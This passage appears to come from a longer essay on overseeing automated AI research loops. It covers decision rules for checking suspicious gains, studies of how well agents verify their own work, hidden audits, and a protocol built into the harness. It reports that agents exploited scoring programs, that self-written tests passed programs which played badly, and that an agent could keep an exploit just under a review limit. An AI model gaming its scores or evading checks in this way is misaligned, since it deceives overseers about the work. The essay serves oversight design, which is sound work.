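Factories face the same choice with incoming parts. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) gives a rule that W. Edwards Deming, an expert on quality control, published in 1986. A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Otherwise, it should inspect none. If inspecting a part costs $1 and accepting a defective one costs $50, the factory should inspect every part when more than 2% are defective.

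With experiments, the overseer doesn't have to choose between all and none, because the size of a gain changes the chance of an error.

### A short example

Suppose a check uses as much computing power as six training runs and always finds any error, and that accepting a false gain makes the next 100 runs worthless. The overseer should then check any result with more than a 6% chance of error (6 ÷ 100). The table applies this rule to the earlier worked example, in which 5% of experiments contained an error and gains from sound experiments were normally distributed.

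| Later runs at risk | Chance of an error that justifies a check | Gains to check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | About 3.0 points or more |
| 100 | 6% | About 2.2 points or more |
| 700 | 0.9% | About 1.0 point or more |

The same gain therefore deserves more scrutiny at the start of a long search than near its end. If real gains have a heavy tail, the chance that a 3-point gain comes from an error is 8% rather than 31%, but the check is still justified with 100 runs at risk. The number of runs at risk and the effort of checking can matter more than the exact shape of the distribution.

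Most checks miss some errors. If the check finds only half of them, the 6% threshold doubles to 12%.

At 4 points the chance of an error was 94%, but checking such a gain can still be better than rejecting it outright. Suppose the agent would need 300 runs to find another real gain of that size. Rejecting the result without a check would then lose 6% × 300, or 18 runs, on average, which is three times as many as the check uses.

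The rule also determines when to stop checking. In the earlier calculation, a test on fresh data reduced the chance of an error from 94% to 45%, and a reimplementation reduced it to about 9%. If the reimplementation takes 20 runs, it is worth doing at 45%, because 45% × 100 is 45, which is more than 20. Another check that takes 20 runs is not worth doing at 9%, because 9% × 100 is only 9.

### How a false baseline wastes later experiments

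Accepting a false gain is harmful in a keep-or-revert loop because the loop compares every later experiment with the false score. Suppose seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the agent finds a change with a real gain of 0.5. The change would beat an accurate baseline about 95% of the time. If luck had made the baseline score 0.8 points too high, the change would beat it only about 16% of the time. If a one-off timing fault had added 4 points to the baseline, the change would practically never beat it.

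The obvious remedy is to rescore the current version from time to time. Researchers disagree about whether this helps in evolutionary algorithms, which also keep the best of several solutions based on noisy scores. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* explains that an algorithm may get stuck for a long time on an overrated solution because every new solution looks worse. The algorithm it analyses therefore rescores the current solution in every round.

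*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) concludes that simple random searches handle noise better without rescoring. Rescoring can give a good solution an unlucky score, and the search may then replace it with a worse one. An overrated solution does less harm than expected, because the search can usually find a nearby solution whose true score is as high. That argument wouldn't apply after a serious timing fault, since no nearby solution could truly reach an impossible score.

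The best direct evidence on language models comes from Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, and the loop kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a small set of examples. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out examples by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 examples, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256.

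Hu and Tang suspect that the loops rejected later rewrites because the baselines had scored high by luck, but they couldn't show that the loops missed real improvements as a result. Few late rewrites were better than the current version, and those were only slightly better. In the one setting where they drew new examples for every round, the final gain did not increase.

A stricter rule that accepted only statistically significant improvements didn't help either. On the question-sorting task, the loop finished 7.4 points behind the simple rule with a smaller model and 12.3 points behind with a larger one. An overseer who demands strong evidence for every small gain may therefore lose more by rejecting real improvements than by accepting some that were due to luck.

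A separate measurement of total progress worked better. Hu and Tang scored the original and current instructions on 64 examples that the loop had never used, which took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still too large to confirm a small improvement. The errors in this study came from luck rather than bugs, so the results are weak evidence about whether to accept a 4-point gain from a broken harness.

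### Why ordinary results need checks too

A researcher who checks only some kinds of results can bias the record, even if every check is sound. Suppose 1,000 experiments include 20 with a fault that adds 3 points and 20 with a fault that subtracts 3. A researcher who looks for faults only after disappointing results will fix the low scores and leave the inflated ones, which will probably be among the best results. One who checks only large gains will fix the inflated scores and leave the low ones, some of which may hide real improvements that the automated loop has already discarded.

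Physicists may have made the first of these mistakes with the speed of light. Several measurements between 1930 and 1940 were about 17 kilometres per second below later values. One suggested explanation is that the experimenters stopped looking for errors once their results were close to the accepted value.

One remedy is to hide the result until the checks are done. In PsyPost's *Blind analysis could reduce bias in social science biology research*, the physicist Saul Perlmutter says this makes people think about sources of error "whether or not they get a surprising result". He suggests asking a colleague to randomise the labels on the groups in an experiment. Similarly, the harness could give a reviewer two versions of a program without revealing which one is new or how either scored.

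*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a fault that checking large gains would not have found. Ganesan's research agent was looking for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 31 inputs in order. The best known network uses 180 comparisons, and fewer is better. The agent that set up the task wrote the scoring range backwards, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 and one with 180 scored 0.455. A record-breaking network with 179 would have scored 0.364.

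The harness had tested the program on known cases, and a second agent had tried to trick the program into accepting invalid networks. Neither check revealed that the scale was reversed. The error did no harm because no agent found a smaller network, but it would have made such a network look like a worse result.

Overseers can look for such faults by auditing ordinary and negative results at random. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, simulated laboratories that have more successors the more they publish, so careless work spreads. Without audits, all but 0.2% of the simulations spiralled towards the highest possible rate of false positives. Randomly auditing a small share of the laboratories' work curbed the spiral, partly because the audited laboratories and their relatives became more careful. A research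 agent won't necessarily become more careful after an audit, but the overseer can fix any faults the audit finds in the harness.

Random audits also provide an estimate of the error rate used in the decision rule. If an overseer thoroughly inspects 30 randomly chosen results and finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 10%. Being equally confident that it is below 1% takes about 300 inspections without an error, so it helps if each one is quick. Ganesan recommends reading the agents' notebooks. Agents exploited his scoring programs four times, and in two cases they had described the exploit in their reports before he noticed it in the scores.

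### What a fixed limit lets through

The simplest way to handle large gains is to hold any change that gains more than a fixed limit for inspection. Ganesan's system does this when it rewrites its own instructions and tools. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a change that gains more than 0.3 must wait for human review. Only one change that the system wrote itself reached this stage, and it gained 0.017, so his experiment doesn't show how well the limit works.

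A fixed limit lets smaller false gains through, and the search then tends to select them. Suppose real gains rarely exceed 0.5 points and the limit is 4. A false gain of 3.9 points passes without inspection and beats almost every real gain. Three faults that each add 1.5 points also pass, although they add 4.5 in total. An agent that learns where the limit is could keep an exploit just below it.

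In Ganesan's main search for solutions, where the limit did not apply, 39 runs beat the solution they started from. In eight of them (about 21%), some or all of the gain came from errors in a scoring program that he later corrected. That share is much higher than the 5% in the worked example.

These problems justify setting the limit from the costs, applying it to the total gain since the last full check, and inspecting a random sample of the results below it, but they don't justify abandoning the limit.

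### NASA and the ozone hole

Another objection is that suspicion of extreme results delays discoveries. The usual example is the Antarctic ozone hole, which the British Antarctic Survey reported in May 1985. In the popular version of the story, NASA's satellite had recorded the hole for years, but its software discarded the readings. *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a student lesson from the Lawrence Hall of Science, says that NASA scientists told the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found them only when they went back through the record.

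The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had heard this story many times and asked NASA about it. His *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990) printed the reply from Richard McPeters, head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that the software never simply discarded data. The satellite instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and transmission or encoding faults were bound to make some of them wrong. The software therefore flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, the standard unit for ozone, as possibly wrong. Nobody had reliably measured a value that low before 1983.

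The team was processing its data about nine months late, so it didn't see the sudden increase in flags in the October 1983 readings until mid-1984. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, say that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The scientists first suspected the ageing satellite but soon ruled that out.

They then compared the readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole. The station reported a normal value of about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180, but the station's value was wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The British station at Halley Bay had correct readings but did not send them to the archive that NASA used.

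The station's data for October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December, the NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference held the following August, and the British paper appeared between those dates. McPeters traces the popular story to a television interview in which a colleague not directly involved in the ozone work gave a wrong answer.

This account comes from NASA scientists defending their own work, but the team's conference submission supports it, because they sent it five months before the British paper appeared. RealClimate (2017) also reports that the team noticed the increase in flags. The software was limited, though, because it calculated ozone from standard atmospheric profiles that all had at least 200 units. It couldn't reliably process much lower readings until the team added new profiles.

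The team was right to check the extreme result against an independent source, but that source was wrong. This error, more than the flagging, caused the months-long delay, so one failed check shouldn't settle the matter. Contrary to the popular story, the program had not deleted the readings, and the team could return to them when better data arrived.

Many flags together were also more informative than one, because these readings all came from one region in one season, and random transmission faults would have been scattered across the globe. An overseer who sees ten experiments exceed the limit in one night should likewise ask what they have in common. It could be a broken harness or a real discovery that all ten use.

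### Agents as their own checkers

A research agent is the most convenient checker, because it already has the code and the results. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ten agents checked their own work on programming and computer-administration tasks. For each attempt, the researchers rebuilt the agent's first complete solution in a fresh environment, scored it with the official test, and compared the score with the verdict of the agent's own checks.

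The agents checked their work 99.53% of the time but detected only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. They repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected, so they repaired roughly 30% of all the wrong solutions.

When an agent's checks reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, but when they reported none, it was correct only 51.52% of the time. The second figure is low partly because the tasks were hard, and the published rates imply that about two-thirds of the first solutions were wrong.

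The detection rates carry over more easily to other tasks. Wrong solutions passed the agents' checks about 38% of the time and correct ones about 90%, so a pass multiplies the odds of an error by roughly 0.43. If the same rates applied to the 4-point gain in the worked example, a pass would reduce the chance of an error from 94% to only about 86%. An overseer should therefore take an agent's warning seriously but give its approval little weight.

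Self-checking is still useful. Between the first complete solution and the final one, accuracy rose by 25.4 points on average.

An agent that also writes the tests can do much worse. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both its program and the tests used to judge it. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but 15 played worse than random button-pressing. This can happen without cheating, because a model's tests may share its program's mistaken assumptions.

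*Blind to What They Can Fix*, by Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), studies programs that run after the agent that wrote them has left. The researchers changed the environment so that a good program stopped working, then recorded whether the checks the agent had built into it raised an alarm. In four of five domains, the checks in programs written by OpenAI's Codex missed 52% to 89% of the failures. In the fifth, they caught all eight failures.

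One program for a submarine game checked that reaching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. A simple rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed only 7% of the failures in that game.

The agents could repair most of the failures once someone called them back. Codex fixed 69 of 77 missed failures in the submarine game and all 92 in two other domains. It also wrote much better checks when the instructions explained that it would be called back only if a check broke. Its misses fell from 69% to 6% in the submarine game and from 95% to 0% in a set of office applications. Three open models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100% in the office applications.

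Cao and colleagues studied sudden losses, not false gains, so these rates don't show how often an agent would miss a leak. But the explanation takes only one paragraph in the agent's instructions, so an overseer might as well include it. Asking for broad coverage instead made the monitors useless, because they raised alarms in 99.8% of the episodes where nothing had changed.

### Checks outside the agent's control

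Guo and colleagues also tested an outside check. A fixed program compares each new version with the current one on hidden games and restores the current version if the new one is clearly worse. The agent can't see or change this check, and learns only whether the harness accepted its version.

On the game Breakout, the average score rose from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini 3 Flash's programs and from 7.4 to 15.2 for GPT-5.5's. In five of six comparisons, programs scored lower on average when the agent could also see the audit scores. Adaptive overfitting to the visible scores could explain this.

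Part of the improvement came from restoring earlier versions. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the harness restored earlier versions according to the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with the hidden audit.

A hidden audit can also accept a false gain. In one run, the audit accepted a new version that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, although true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit then rejected all 19 later versions. They scored at most 8.0, so the better earlier version would have beaten them too, but the loop could not return to it.

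*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a stricter outside check that limits the chance of false acceptances over a whole run. The check compares two systems on the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails, and divides one error allowance among all the comparisons that could arise. The agent again learns only the accept-or-reject decisions. The check guards against lucky results on a reused test set, but not against a test that measures the wrong thing.

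A separate AI model can be a very good checker. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built a benchmark called CRED by planting known kinds of error in economics papers on the effects of government policies. The best models found about 30% of single planted errors eighteen months before the study and about five in six by February 2026. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price of finding half of the errors also fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

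That is far better than the 61% the terminal agents detected, but the tasks are very different. The CRED models read someone else's finished paper and looked for errors from a fixed classification. Recall fell when a paper contained several errors, and the models' stated confidence was too unreliable for deciding when a human could skip the review. A high detection rate also doesn't show how many sound papers a model wrongly flags.

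Nobody has shown that the 99% applies to machine-learning experiments, where the fault may be in code or data that the paper doesn't describe. An older detector did no better than chance when given only the paper, and much better when also given the code and trace. Current models would probably do better, but they would still need the code and trace.

The agent should run its own checks first, because they are convenient and its warnings are usually right. The decision to accept a large gain should depend on something the agent can't edit, such as a hidden audit or a different model with access to the trace. Human reviewers should spend their time on cases where those checks disagree and on a few chosen at random.

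### A protocol for an automated loop

An overseer could build the following steps into the harness, so that the agent can't skip them:

1. **Write down the expected gain before the run.** The agent records what it will change, the gain it expects and the largest gain it would believe. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) uses an experiment card for this, which stores the prediction and the outcome and which nobody can alter later. If an agent's predictions are usually wrong, the overseer should give them less weight.

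2. **Quarantine outliers.** The harness holds any result above the limit, any unexpectedly large loss and a random sample of ordinary results. It does not delete them or make them the new baseline. Meanwhile, the agent continues from the old baseline, so a slow check doesn't stop the search.

3. **Preserve the trace.** Before anyone reruns anything, the harness saves the exact code, data version, random seeds, predictions, logs and notes. Otherwise, a rerun might overwrite the evidence of a fault that occurred only once.

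4. **Run the checks, starting with those that need the least computing power.** The overseer chooses checks that could expose the most likely errors, includes at least one that the agent doesn't control, and stops when another check would cost more than it is likely to save. Before a result becomes the baseline, the harness replaces its original score with the average of new runs.

5. **Accept, reject or report the result as unresolved.** If the checks agree that the gain is real, the new version becomes the baseline. If they find an error that explains the gain, the agent repairs it and runs the experiment again. If they disagree, the old baseline stays, and the report gives the measured gain, the checks it passed and failed, and the evidence that would settle the question. NASA's team was in this position in the summer of 1984, with a satellite reading below 180 units and a ground reading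 of 300.
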